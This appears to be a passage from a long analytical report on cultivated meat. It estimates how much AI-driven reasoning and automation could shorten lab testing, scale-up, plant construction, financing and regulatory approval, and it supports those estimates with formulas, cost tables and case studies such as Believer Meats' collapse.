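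A company can also choose hardier cells. *Cell sources and engineering strategies for cultured meat production* describes fibroblasts, which make connective tissue, as the best suited to industrial conditions because they resist changes in acidity, oxygen and shear. GFI points out that bird cells tolerate more ammonia than mammalian cells. But tolerance alone wouldn't be enough. To match the 110 grams per litre of Humbird's improved cell, his wild-type cell would have to withstand about 78 millimoles of ammonia per litre, far above the published limits of 2 to 10.

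Thick tissue shows most clearly how people can obey a law of nature and still get around its consequences. Oxygen diffuses into tissue from the surface, and the cells use it up on the way. For a flat piece of tissue, the depth it reaches is

L = √(2DC/q)

where D measures how fast oxygen diffuses, C is its concentration at the surface and q is the rate at which the tissue consumes it. *From 2D Myotube Cultures to 3D Engineered Skeletal Muscle Constructs* puts the practical limit at about 100 to 200 micrometres. The centre of a steak two centimetres thick is 10,000 micrometres from either surface, or 50 to 100 times too deep. Because of the square root, reaching it would take 2,500 to 10,000 times as much oxygen at the surface.

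Animals solve this with blood vessels, and engineers can copy them. *Open-source bioreactor delivers electrical and perfusion stimulation* describes heart tissue two millimetres thick that was kept alive by pumping medium through it. The formula still holds, but the pumped medium brings a supply of oxygen close to each cell.

The same distinction applies to the other limits.

| Limit | What nature fixes | What belongs to a design |
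|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | A kilogram of cells that is about a fifth protein needs roughly a quarter of a kilogram of amino acids | Their source, purity and price |
| Gas exchange | Cells that burn sugar release about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen | Bubbles, the cap on gas flow and the shape of the tank |
| Waste | Nitrogen that cells take in but don't use has to go somewhere | How much of it becomes ammonia, how much the cells tolerate and how the plant removes it |
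| Crowding | A suspension thickens sharply once cells fill about a quarter of it | The choice to grow cells in suspension, since living tissue is far denser |
| Thickness | Oxygen diffuses only a fraction of a millimetre into living tissue | The spacing of channels or fibres |
| Growth | A cell has to double its contents before each division if its descendants are to stay the same size | The doubling time of a particular cell line and its need for added growth factors |

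Most of the numbers that restrict Humbird's plant are in the right-hand column, so the objection is largely correct about what is possible. *From quiescence to hypertrophy* (Wilkinson, Tosh and Ellis, 2026) likewise treats cell-line engineering as a way to make the whole process cheaper and simpler. Humbird's $37 is a poor guide to the lowest cost any future process could reach.

The objection is weaker as an argument about speed. Aircraft outperform birds partly because engineers could build them without feathers or muscle. Animal cells are the product in cultivated meat, so companies can't replace them, and every new reactor or medium has to keep them alive.

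Getting around one limit often creates another obstacle. Moulange and McAuliffe expect genetically modified components to face a heavier regulatory burden, so editing a cell to need no growth factors may make the medium cheaper but slow approval. Hollow fibres address the diffusion problem but create a manufacturing one, because a steak measuring 10 by 2 centimetres in cross-section, with a fibre every 0.4 millimetres, would need about 12,500 of them. Researchers at the University of Tokyo have used a hollow-fibre reactor, with robot-assisted assembly, to grow pieces of chicken weighing more than 10 grams, but they then had to remove the fibres. Food Processing's *Next-gen nuggets using chunky cultured chicken* reports that the taste and texture still need work.

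Finally, people have to test each workaround, because even a correct plan can give different results depending on how it is carried out. In *Same hydrolase knockouts, different outcomes*, researchers disabled the same set of genes in CHO cells using two editing procedures. The original cells reached 25 million per millilitre. The lines edited step by step reached 15 to 17 million, while those with several genes edited together mostly reached 17 to 21 million, though one reached only 11 million. At harvest, between 21% and 80% of the cells in the edited lines were alive, compared with more than 90% in the original. The researchers knew which genes they wanted to disable, but they still had to grow the cells to find out how well the edited lines would grow and survive.

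## Timing the laboratory work

Researchers test biological ideas in rounds, so a project takes roughly the length of a round multiplied by the number of rounds. Better reasoning can reduce the number of rounds, but it does much less to shorten a round in which cells have to grow.

### One round of testing

A round consists of design, preparation, cell growth, measurement and analysis. *Multi‐information source Bayesian optimization of culture media for cellular agriculture* (Cosenza, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory routine in enough detail to time most of these steps. The researchers were looking for a better medium for a line of mouse muscle cells that grow attached to a plastic surface.

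| Step | Time | What instant reasoning would change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Minutes of computing, plus people's decisions | Removes nearly all of it |
| Preparation | Two days to revive frozen cells, plus mixing the recipes | Little, though better scheduling can have cells ready |
| Growth | Three days for a quick test, six for a reliable one | Nothing, unless a shorter test is good enough |
| Measurement | 1.5 to 4 hours for a dye to act, or a cell count | Very little |
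| Analysis | Minutes of computing, plus people's decisions | Removes nearly all of it |

The computing times in the table are typical of such work. *Accelerating cell culture media development using Bayesian optimization-based iterative experimental design* (Narayanan, Hinckley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software took two to four minutes to propose each experiment. The reliable test takes eight days from frozen cells, not counting time spent thinking.

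Relying on the three-day test would halve the growth time, but its quick dyes gave similar readings for good and mediocre media. The dyes also show only how cells do in their first three days, while Cosenza and colleagues expect production to need more than ten passages (transfers of growing cells to fresh medium). At three days each, ten passages take a month. The team checked its best medium over four passages, which took 12 days.

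### How long cells take to fill a tank

The time needed to grow a full batch follows from the number of doublings:

doublings = log₂(final number of cells ÷ starting number)

With 16,000 litres of liquid at the improved cell's 110 grams per litre, Humbird's production tank holds 1,760 kilograms of cells, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴ cells of 3,000 picograms each. Growing that many from one cell takes 49 doublings, or seven weeks at one doubling a day. (The 51 doublings calculated earlier were for smaller cells and a larger harvest.)

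Most batches start from a frozen stock instead. The table gives the days of uninterrupted growth needed to fill the tank.

| Starting stock | Doublings | Days if cells double every 12 hours | Every 24 hours | Every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 49 | 25 | 49 | 98 |
| A vial of ten million cells | 26 | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| A frozen bag of a billion cells | 19 | 10 | 19 | 38 |

A stock ten times larger saves only 3.3 doublings. Faster-growing cells help more, since halving the doubling time halves every figure.

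Smaller tanks save relatively little time. A 200-litre pilot tank at the same density holds a hundredth as many cells but still takes 19 days to fill from a vial, and even a two-litre vessel takes 12 or 13. Density also has little effect, since stopping at the wild-type cell's 7 grams per litre would shorten the batch by only four days.

A working plant can harvest more often than every 26 days, because it can start a new vial every few days or keep some of one harvest to seed the next. The 26-day wait applies to the first batch and to every change that requires a new frozen stock. A company that switches to a better cell line, for example, waits almost four weeks for the first full tank of it.

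### Cell lines, adaptation and pilot batches

Creating a stable cell line takes much longer than testing a medium. GFI APAC gives a range of 6 to 18 months, which includes isolating cells, getting them to divide indefinitely, choosing among candidates and checking the result. Better reasoning about which genes to edit could avoid many failed candidates.

A company still has to check that the cell line keeps its properties for as long as production needs it to. Suppose the company grows one chosen cell into a bank of 200 vials with ten million cells each. That takes 31 doublings, and filling a tank from one of the vials takes another 26, so the cells in the tank are 57 generations removed from the original cell. Frozen stocks save later batches the wait for the first 31 doublings, but those doublings still count toward the cells' age.

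At one doubling a day, the company needs at least 57 days to make the bank and see how its cells behave at production age. If the first candidate worked and everything else were instant, the work would take about two months instead of 6 to 18, a 3- to 10-fold speedup. With cells that double every two days, the speedup would be 1.6- to 5-fold. Both ranges are optimistic because they assume that no candidate fails.

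Adapting cells to grow without serum and to float freely in suspension is also slow, and companies publish little about how long it takes. Technicians usually change the conditions gradually. At each step, the cells that tolerate the change outgrow the others over several generations. If technicians remove the serum in five steps, move the cells into suspension in three, and wait three passages of three days at each step, the adaptation takes 72 days. A better plan that needed only three steps in total would take 27 days, but skipping too many steps might kill the culture, and the technicians would have to start again from a frozen vial.

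A pilot batch, in a tank of a few hundred litres, takes about 19 days by the calculation above, plus time to prepare the equipment and analyse the harvest. Reasoning can reduce the number of failed batches but barely shortens a successful one.

Buying or borrowing a cell line can save more time than any of these improvements. In 2025 GFI acquired cattle cells from SCiFi Foods, which had gone out of business, and arranged for a cell bank at Tufts University to distribute them. The cells already divide indefinitely and grow in suspension. Moulange and McAuliffe report GFI's estimate that this saved the industry millions of dollars and "years of cell line development time", but note that nobody has independently checked it.

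### Three ways to save time

AI and automation can speed up testing by reducing the wait between experiments, the number of experiments, or the number of rounds needed to run them. To see how these gains combine, imagine a team that tests 80 recipes, ten at a time. Each round takes eight days of laboratory work and six days of planning, analysis and waiting for people.

| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days | Speedup |
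|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 14 | 112 | 1 |
| No thinking or waiting | 8 | 8 | 64 | 1.75 |
| Half as many recipes | 4 | 14 | 56 | 2 |
| Twice as many recipes at once | 4 | 14 | 56 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 8 | 16 | 7 |

The three gains multiply, but running more experiments at once takes more incubators, cells, and staff or robots. If the laboratory stays as it is, the team gets only the first two gains, for a speedup of 3.5.

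Parallel testing also makes it harder to reduce the number of experiments. If the team ran all 80 recipes at once, it would finish in eight days, but no result could influence the choice of another recipe. A team that tests one recipe at a time learns the most from each but needs the most rounds. The number of experiments a method saves can therefore be a poor guide to how many months it saves.

### Bayesian optimisation step by step

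Bayesian optimisation is the most common way for software to choose the next recipes. It suits problems where each test is expensive and no reliable formula predicts the result.

1. The researchers choose the ingredients, the allowed amounts and a score, such as cell growth or growth per dollar.
2. They test a small set of recipes spread widely across the possibilities.
3. The software fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. For every untested recipe, the model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ, which is larger for recipes unlike any tested so far.
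4. A formula called an acquisition function combines μ and σ into a measure of how useful each test would be.
5. The researchers test the recipes that rank highest, add the results to the data and return to step 3. They stop when the scores level off or the budget runs out.

Parsaee, Stahn and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media*, use two acquisition functions. The upper confidence bound is μ + κσ, where a larger κ favours uncertain recipes. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a recipe should beat the best score so far, f, counting any result below f as zero:

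EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − f)/σ

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Suppose the best medium so far scores 100, and the software is comparing three invented recipes.

| Recipe | μ | σ | Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the best so far | 105 | 2 | 109 | 5.0 |
| B, unlike anything tested | 95 | 20 | 135 | 5.7 |
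| C, close to a poor recipe | 80 | 5 | 90 | Almost 0 |

Both formulas select recipe B, even though its predicted score is below the current best. B has a fair chance of scoring much higher, and testing it would give the model data from an unexplored region. If B fails, its predicted score and uncertainty both fall, and the software will probably choose A next.

The method shows what careful selection can achieve without any knowledge of biology. An AI that reasoned as well as the best experts could also rule out ingredients in advance or suggest new ones.

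### What the medium studies found

Cosenza and colleagues used this method in 2022 to adjust 14 ingredients. They tested ten recipes per round, giving the reliable six-day test to three and the quick dye tests to the rest. After 81 experiments they had a medium that produced 181% more cells than a common commercial one, for 1.6% more money. (The paper's discussion gives the improvement as 227%, but that is the improvement over the medium from a rival method.)

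The comparison method was a classical design of experiments, in which a statistical plan fixes each set of tests in advance. It used 132 experiments and found nothing better than the commercial medium. The comparison gave Bayesian optimisation an advantage, because the classical design relied entirely on one of the quick dyes. The best medium Bayesian optimisation found still contained about 10% fetal bovine serum, so it wasn't suitable for commercial meat production.

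The Bayesian search used fewer experiments than the classical plan, but it didn't necessarily take fewer days. The classical plan had five sets of three-day tests, which would take 15 days of growth in a laboratory large enough to run each set at once, or 48 days in one with room for only about ten recipes at a time. The Bayesian search had eight rounds and a final check, which at six days each would take up to 54 days of growth. It found a much better medium, but this study doesn't show that it found one sooner.

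A follow-up in 2023 produced a serum-free medium. New Harvest, a nonprofit that funds research on cultivated meat, reports that it gave 23% more growth at 62.5% of the starting medium's cost. The recipe depended on the cell type, so researchers would have to repeat the optimisation for new cells.

Narayanan and colleagues applied the method to two other problems in 2025. They first blended four commercial media to keep human immune cells alive for three days. They raised the share of surviving cells from about 60% to 75–80% with 24 experiments in four rounds. They then tuned eight signalling proteins in 12 experiments to preserve the mixture of cell types.

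The second problem was to get more of three proteins from yeast. The work took about 90 experiments in seven rounds, over one to one and a half months. Each round therefore lasted four to six days on average, although yeast can double in a few hours. For organisms that grow this fast, cell growth accounts for little of the time a round takes.

Narayanan and colleagues say they needed 3 to 30 times fewer experiments than standard fixed designs would have. They calculated the size of those designs without running them, so the larger figures mostly reflect how quickly the designs grow as researchers add ingredients.

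Parsaee and colleagues made a more even comparison in August 2026. They fitted models to six published datasets on cell media, used the models to generate artificial datasets, and tested how well different search methods found the best recipe. Classical designs typically needed two to three times as many tests as Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. More complex models, such as neural networks, often did worse.

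If the number of rounds falls in the same proportion, q in the extended version of Amdahl's law is between a third and a half for this kind of work. That reduction would be useful but not transformative, and laboratories can already achieve it with free software. Future AI would need better knowledge of cells to improve on it.

*A repurposing screen of 29 media mixtures* cites a study by Lin and colleagues that shows how knowledge of metabolism can guide experiments. They analysed the metabolism of chicken fibroblasts and identified 28 substances associated with better growth. They sorted these into 11 groups, used 12 experiments to find the three most important groups, and adjusted those three with 15 more. The cells reached a 40.7% higher density after just 27 experiments, though the metabolic analysis also required laboratory work.

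### Autonomous laboratories

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes earlier examples that made inorganic materials and designed proteins. In newer laboratories, a large language model often writes the instructions for the equipment. A mistake in those instructions can waste scarce material or break a machine.

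The largest published example close to cell culture comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the recipes, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

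The six rounds took six months and used 480 plates with about 29,500 different recipes. Across the whole project, the team tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The cost per gram of a standard test protein fell to $422, from $698 for the best previously published recipe, and the yield rose by 27%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises the last three rounds, which took two months. Before these rounds, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record.

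This is strong evidence for the gain from parallel testing. The first round alone covered 7,502 recipes, which would take more than 14 years at ten a week. The evidence about reasoning is harder to interpret. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got its new tools and the paper, but the team had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The $698 figure is also another laboratory's published result, which the team didn't reproduce alongside its own.

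A reaction usually took 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation, less than 3% of the six-month project. Thinking was also fast. The preprint doesn't report how long each task took, but it describes a lot of work by people, who prepared and loaded the reagents, wrote the robots' protocols and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. When repeated measurements in the first round varied by more than 40%, they changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately.

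Cultivated meat researchers would have the same practical work to do, but the biology is slower. Replacing the 20-hour reaction with a six-day cell test would add about a month over six rounds. In the Scientific American article *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, describes scientists' surprise at starting an experiment in the evening and having data by morning. If an automated laboratory starts a cell test in the evening, the cells will have doubled only about once by the next evening.

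Long experiments also give errors more time to accumulate. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists unnoticed failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the reasons laboratory work departs from the plan. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, expect people to oversee AI decisions in this field's laboratories in the near term. Moulange and McAuliffe write that cultivated meat companies are short of money and fully automated laboratories are expensive.

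### Why simulation can't yet replace the experiments

If a computer could predict how cells behave, researchers could skip most rounds of experiments. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system, such as a bioreactor and its cells, that researchers fit to data and use for virtual experiments. The French company Gourmey and its partner DeepLife have built one for bird cells. The companies say it already informs commercial-scale production, but we can't tell from that how many real experiments it replaced.

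Researchers have to run experiments to build a simulation before it can reduce the number they need. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a study by Yoshida and colleagues, who wanted bacteria to make more of a fluorescent protein by adjusting 31 ingredients. They grew 81 cultures, trained a neural network on the results and used the network to search for better recipes. They then tested 20 of these recipes, and the final result was 1.4 times as good as the best of the original 81.

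Much of the data needed for cultivated meat isn't public. Parsaee and colleagues had to use data from human blood cells, rat muscle cells and a human cancer line, because they found no public dataset for cells from animals that people commonly eat. They mention a rule of thumb that a good model needs at least ten data points for each variable. By that rule, modelling a medium with 30 ingredients requires testing at least 300 recipes, which would take 30 weeks at ten a week. Bayesian optimisation can find a good recipe with fewer tests, but it leaves most of the possible recipes poorly understood.

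Companies keep some of the missing data secret. Moulange and McAuliffe point out that each new company therefore probably repeats mistakes others have already fixed. If ten companies each spend 30 weeks on similar tests, the industry has done almost six years of work and may have learned little more than one company could have alone. Several experts told them that the modelling would often be fairly simple if open data existed. Better reasoning can extract more from a dataset, but it doesn't give access to competitors' unpublished results. The nonprofit Food System Innovations and the Bezos Earth Fund are funding open data and tools, which would directly address this problem.

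Even shared data may not apply in another setting. Narayanan and colleagues found that each of their three proteins needed a different medium, although the same species of yeast made all of them. When they added new ingredients to the search for one protein, the best sugars changed too. Reusing the old model still helped, but the larger search took 72 more experiments, only about 20% fewer than the estimated 90 or more needed from scratch.

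The shape of the container can matter as much as the recipe. Smith and colleagues tested their best recipes in three kinds of container, each holding 20 microlitres of liquid. The table compares the cheapest recipe with the one that worked most consistently across containers.

| Container | Surface area per volume (mm² per mm³) | Yield of the cheapest recipe (grams per litre) | Yield of the most consistent recipe (grams per litre) |
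|---|---|---|---|
| Plate with 384 wells | 1 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Plate with 96 wells | 3 | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 2-millilitre tube | 5 | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The two recipes performed equally well in tubes, but one yielded more than twice as much as the other in both kinds of plate. Measurements for the consistent recipe varied widely in the smallest wells, so the exact ratio there is uncertain. The team thinks the containers differ mainly in how much oxygen reaches the liquid. Training a model only on the tube data would have given no basis for choosing between the recipes.

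Moving from a bench vessel to a factory tank changes the conditions much more. In the formula Humbird uses, mixing time rises with the tank's diameter to the power of 2/3, if its shape and the stirring power per litre stay the same. A 20,000-litre tank has 10,000 times the volume of a two-litre one and about 21.5 times the diameter, so mixing takes nearly eight times as long. Cells can then spend longer in places with too little oxygen or too much fresh feed.

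If cells in the small vessel always had enough oxygen, the data don't show how they respond when it runs short. Two digital twins could fit those data equally well but make opposite predictions for the large tank, and more analysis of the same data could not show which was right. A good experimenter can get some of the missing information cheaply by making the oxygen in a small vessel rise and fall as it would in a large tank, but this reproduces only the problems the experimenter expects.

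Moulange and McAuliffe report that companies still run real bioreactors at each increase in scale to check that the cells behave as expected. If a company uses tanks of 2, 200 and 20,000 litres, and starts each run from a frozen vial after seeing the previous result, growth alone takes 13 + 19 + 26 = 58 days at one doubling a day. Running all three at once would take 26 days, but the company would have to pay for the largest batch before knowing whether the smaller ones had worked.

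## Timing plants, finance and permission to sell

A laboratory can test a medium in about a week, and a company can fill its first large tank in about a month. Building a plant, financing it and getting permission to sell the meat each take much longer. Much of that time is spent on construction and waiting for funders and regulators to decide.

### How long a plant takes

Believer Meats, an Israeli company, broke ground in December 2022 on a plant in Wilson, North Carolina, with a planned output of at least 10,000 metric tons a year (Food Engineering, *BELIEVER Meats Breaks Ground on Meat Production Facility*). WLJ's *Believer Meats sued over unpaid construction bills* (2025) reports that the plant was completed in July 2025, while the builder, Gray Construction, says August, according to AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat co Believer Meats sued by design build firm for $34m*. Construction took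 31 or 32 months. The time from decision to operation was longer, because Believer first had to choose a site, commission a design and raise money, and a finished plant still needs trial runs.

An experienced drug manufacturer can build faster. Samsung Biologics, a South Korean company that grows animal cells to make drugs for other firms, started building its fifth plant in April 2023 and began operating it in April 2025. The plant's tanks hold 180,000 litres in total. Samsung had already built four plants in the same city, and it had customers and cash.

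If better planning had let Believer match Samsung's 24 months, construction would have gone about 1.3 times as fast. Samsung reached that pace with practice and money, so the gap doesn't show how much time reasoning alone could save. An AI could produce a design almost instantly and find a better order for the work, but builders would still have to pour concrete, weld pipes and wait for equipment.

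Companies can sometimes avoid construction. GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) describes the Australian company Vow's plant in Sydney, which has 35,000 litres of tanks and room for ten more production lines of similar size, so Vow can expand without putting up another building. Young companies can also rent equipment at Cultivate at Scale, a shared facility in Maastricht backed by €12.5 million of Dutch public money. But shared facilities mostly help with pilot batches, and a company that wants to sell thousands of tons still needs a large plant.

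Large-scale production can lag years behind permission to sell. Upside could legally sell its chicken in the United States from June 2023, but it announced its commercial-scale launch in November 2026, 41 months later.

### Eleven to 44 times the drug industry's tanks

One plant can show that cultivated meat is affordable, but displacing much conventional meat would take hundreds of plants. Moulange and McAuliffe cite an estimate that making about 0.3% of the world's projected 2030 meat output would require 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's bioreactor capacity.

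The estimate comes from Brennan, Katz and colleagues (2021), in the consultancy McKinsey's *Cultivated meat: Out of the lab, into the frying pan*. They imagine an industry selling 1.5 million tonnes in 2030, out of a projected 531 million tonnes of meat and seafood. At the productivity of the time, they calculate, it would need 220 to 440 million litres of tanks. They put the drug industry's cell-culture capacity at 10 to 20 million litres, using McKinsey's own database. The range follows from pairing opposite extremes:

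220 million ÷ 20 million = 11

440 million ÷ 10 million = 44

The comparison uses the drug industry's capacity in 2021 or earlier, and drug companies have built more since. Samsung's fifth plant alone adds 1% to 2% to McKinsey's total. But the result depends much more on how much meat each litre of tank volume can produce in a year. The table repeats the calculation with Humbird's fed-batch plant and with the productivity that Elliot Swartz of GFI forecast for 2036.

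| Source of the productivity figure | Kilograms per litre of tank per year | Litres needed for 1.5 million tonnes | Multiple of the drug industry's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbird's fed-batch plant | 14 | 106 million | 5 to 11 |
| McKinsey | 3.4 to 6.8 | 220 to 440 million | 11 to 44 |
| Swartz's forecast | 0.8 | 1.8 billion | 91 to 183 |

A shortage of tanks is a physical bottleneck, but better reasoning can do a lot to ease it. If a better cell line doubles the meat from each tank, the industry needs half as many tanks. But at Humbird's productivity, the industry would need about 220 plants at $328 million each, or $72 billion in total.

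Builders can work on many plants at once, so 220 plants wouldn't take 220 times as long as one. The limits would be money, skilled people and manufacturing capacity. Moulange and McAuliffe point out that drug companies and makers of other fermented proteins compete for the same engineers and steel fabricators, and that drug companies can usually pay more. FoodNavigator-Asia's *Cell-based disruption* (2021) reports that GFI's scenario for supplying 10% of the meat market involved factories with 130 tanks of 10,000 litres each, about ten times the capacity of the largest cell-culture facility ever built.

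### Where the money went

Investors put about $1 billion into cultivated meat companies in 2021. The figures below come from Moulange and McAuliffe, who took them mostly from GFI.

| Year | Investment | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1 billion | — |
| 2022 | $922 million | About −8% |
| 2023 | $226 million | −75% |
| 2024 | $139 million | −38% |
| 2025 | $74 million | −47% |

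Part of the fall is a correction from 2021, when interest rates were low and venture capital had a record year in every sector. But investment in cultivated meat fell by 75% from 2022 to 2023, while venture capital as a whole fell by 35%, so investors also seem to have lost confidence in this industry in particular.

The AI boom may have made the shortage worse, since AI companies attracted nearly half of the world's venture funding in 2025. Moulange and McAuliffe note that AI could also reduce how much money a cultivated meat company needs, by saving experiments and staff time. That would lower research budgets much more than the cost of a plant.

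GFI puts the total raised since 2016 at $3.4 billion. Humbird's 15 plants, which would make 0.03% of the world's meat, would together cost almost $5 billion. At the 2025 rate of fundraising, the sector would need more than four years to raise the money for one plant, even if it spent nothing on research or salaries. Three companies, Aleph Farms, Mosa Meat and BlueNalu, received 78% of the 2025 total, leaving about $16 million for all the others.

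New plants still attract some money. In November 2026 the South Korean company SeaWith signed a memorandum of understanding to invest ₩20 billion ($14.9 million) in a factory at a regional food technology centre (Mridul, 2026, *South Korea's SeaWith to Build $15M Cultivated Meat Facility*). The sum equals a fifth of the sector's investment in 2025, but a memorandum is usually a statement of intent, and one of Humbird's plants would cost 22 times as much.

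GFI expects large private funding rounds to remain rare until more companies can show a near-term route to profit. It recommends building in stages and combining private investment with public and philanthropic money. That advice is sensible for a company trying to survive, but building in stages delays full scale.

### What waiting costs

A company that can find investors still has to pay them for the risk they take. In Humbird's fed-batch model, raising the required return from 7.5% to 15% a year adds about $2.60 per kilogram.

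Delay adds to the cost because investors also expect a return for the years when the plant earns nothing. The table gives the capital charge per kilogram, assuming the company spends all the money at the start of the wait and repays it over ten years of production.

| Wait before the first sale | 7.5% return | 15% return | 25% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.00 | $9.60 | $13.50 |
| One year | $7.60 | $11.10 | $16.90 |
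| Three years | $8.70 | $14.60 | $26.40 |

At a 15% return, shortening the wait for approval from three years to one saves about $3.50 per kilogram, which is more than the cost of growth factors in Humbird's plant. Faster approval can therefore lower the meat's price as well as allow earlier sales.

Better reasoning might also reduce the return investors require, if it made a plant's costs and output more predictable. But investors have seen many optimistic cost models and may not trust another forecast. Two years of reliable operation at a plant would be stronger evidence, but better reasoning can't shorten the time needed to produce it.

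### An approved product and a finished plant

Believer Meats had most of what the industry's supporters say a company needs, including a cheap medium. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in late July 2025 that it had no further questions about the company's chicken, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) approved the label in early November, according to Food Processing's *Believer Meats Shuts Down Operations*. By then Gray had finished the plant, which could make 12,000 tonnes a year.

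Believer hadn't finished paying for its plant. Food Processing reports that in October the company agreed to a payment plan with a first instalment due by 5 December, which Gray says it never received. Gray sued over an alleged $34 million in unpaid bills. Green Queen's *Cultivated Meat Startup Believer Meats Shuts Down After USDA Approval* reports that Believer closed about a week later, just over a month after becoming the fifth company allowed to sell cultivated meat in the United States.

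A North Carolina court then appointed a receiver to sell the factory and repay Gray and a bank (AgFunderNews, *US receiver to liquidate Believer Meats' factory and assets*). The parent company went through separate proceedings in Israel, which an American bankruptcy court recognised in May 2026 on the understanding that they didn't cover the factory (Bloomberg Law, *Israeli Cultivated Meat Company Gets US Bankruptcy Recognition*, 2026). In June, Upside confirmed that it was interested in buying the site (Harvey, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*, 2026). A buyer would skip most of the 31 months of construction but would still have to adapt the equipment to its own cells.

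Perishable News' *Inside The Stunning Collapse of Believer Meats* (2025) puts the cost of Believer's plant at $125 million. That is about $10 per kilogram of yearly capacity, compared with $48 in Humbird's model. If the plant had run at full capacity, a 15% return over ten years would have added only about $2 to the cost of each kilogram. This is encouraging evidence about the cost of building plants, but Believer closed before showing that its plant could reach its stated output.

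The case shows that approval and a finished plant aren't enough to keep a company in business, but not that money was the only thing missing. Investors may have refused to invest more because they doubted that the meat would be cheap enough or that people would buy it. A better analyst might have advised Believer to build a smaller plant or secure all the money before starting. By the autumn of 2025, however, the company needed $34 million, nearly half as much as the whole sector raised that year.

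### How long approval takes

Each government divides the decision differently, and the published times cover different parts of the process.

| Place | Who decides | Times on record | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA, then the USDA for most livestock and poultry | From the FDA's letter to USDA approval, seven months for Upside and just over three for Believer | Legal, except in states with bans |
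| Singapore | The Singapore Food Agency | The agency estimates 9 to 12 months for a review | Legal since 2020 |
| United Kingdom | The Food Standards Agency and Food Standards Scotland advise, and ministers decide | The agencies accepted a first application as complete in July 2025 | The Food Standards Agency suggested in March that approval could come within five years |
| European Union | The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Commission and the member states | Roughly 2.5 years for a typical novel food | No product approved by September |

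The American figures cover only the end of the process. Before the FDA sends its letter, the company must produce safety data and the agency must review them. Wildtype's salmon needed no second approval, because the FDA alone regulates most cultivated seafood.

Friedrich complains that approvals have taken years after agencies finished their reviews. Upside and Believer didn't wait that long, although other companies may have.

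In the European Union, the law gives EFSA nine months to assess a complete application and the Commission another seven to draft a decision. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft. The clock stops whenever EFSA asks the company for more data, which helps explain why a process with 16 months of legal deadlines can take 30.

The French company Parima, formerly Gourmey, submitted the British application for a cultivated foie gras. Acceptance meant only that the file was complete and that the full safety assessment could begin. The British agencies also run a "sandbox" programme, in which companies and regulators work out together what evidence an application needs, and published the first guidance from it in December 2025.

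Later applicants may have an easier time, even without AI, because regulators who have already decided what to ask can ask it sooner. Australia and New Zealand created rules for cultivated meat while assessing Vow's quail, and finished them in April 2025. Parima applied there in October 2025 for a cultivated duck ingredient and expected the evaluation to end by August 2026, ten months later.

### What AI could take off a review

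Data requests account for much of the delay in Europe. Moulange and McAuliffe cite Le Bloch and colleagues (2025), who analysed 292 applications for novel foods of all kinds in the European Union. EFSA asked applicants for additional data 2.7 times on average, and answering these requests took 47% of the total evaluation time, with a spread of 25 percentage points either way.

In a 30-month evaluation, the 47% of the time spent waiting for companies to answer requests is about 14 months, or roughly five months per request. If companies could answer instantly, evaluations would go about 1.9 times as fast. Vastly better reasoning would make instant answers possible only where the answer was already in the company's data. If EFSA asks for another toxicity test or measurements from more production batches, someone has to run the test or grow the batches.

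An AI could still help by predicting the requests. Suppose EFSA makes three requests, and each requires a different five-month study. Answering them one after another would take 15 months. A company that foresaw all three could run the studies at the same time before applying, which would take five months and save ten.

Moulange and McAuliffe guess that AI could save 6 to 12 months of a 2.5-year approval, a speedup of between 1.25 and 1.7. They assume that AI halves both the time companies spend preparing applications and the time agency reviewers spend on the scientific evidence, and they call both assumptions likely optimistic. They have low to medium confidence in the result.

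The guess also implies that preparation and review together take 12 to 24 months. If AI made both instant, approval would take 6 to 18 months instead of 30. Vastly better reasoning alone would save less time than that, because preparing an application includes laboratory tests, and the assumption is that human reviewers keep their current working methods.

Agencies are already adopting AI. The FDA has an internal tool called Elsa that helps staff read and summarise documents, and in December 2025 the agency gave all its employees access to AI agents for more complex work, including safety reviews. Moulange and McAuliffe couldn't tell whether this speeds up decisions about new foods, since the FDA mostly reviews drugs and medical devices.

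Human sign-off remains partly because the law makes particular officials responsible for the decision. A faster summary helps an official who spends most of the time reading, but helps much less if the file is waiting in a queue or for a committee's next meeting. Someone would have to persuade governments to change these rules, and officials face more blame for approving an unsafe food than for taking another six months.

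The scientific questions also differ between products. Jaydee Hanson of the Center for Food Safety, an American advocacy group, is quoted in FoodNavigator as saying that safety largely depends on "what is being cultivated". For example, Aleph Farms grows its beef on a plant-protein scaffold, while Upside uses no scaffold. No study has found that cultivated meat harms people, but evidence about long-term consumption is limited and can only be gathered over time.

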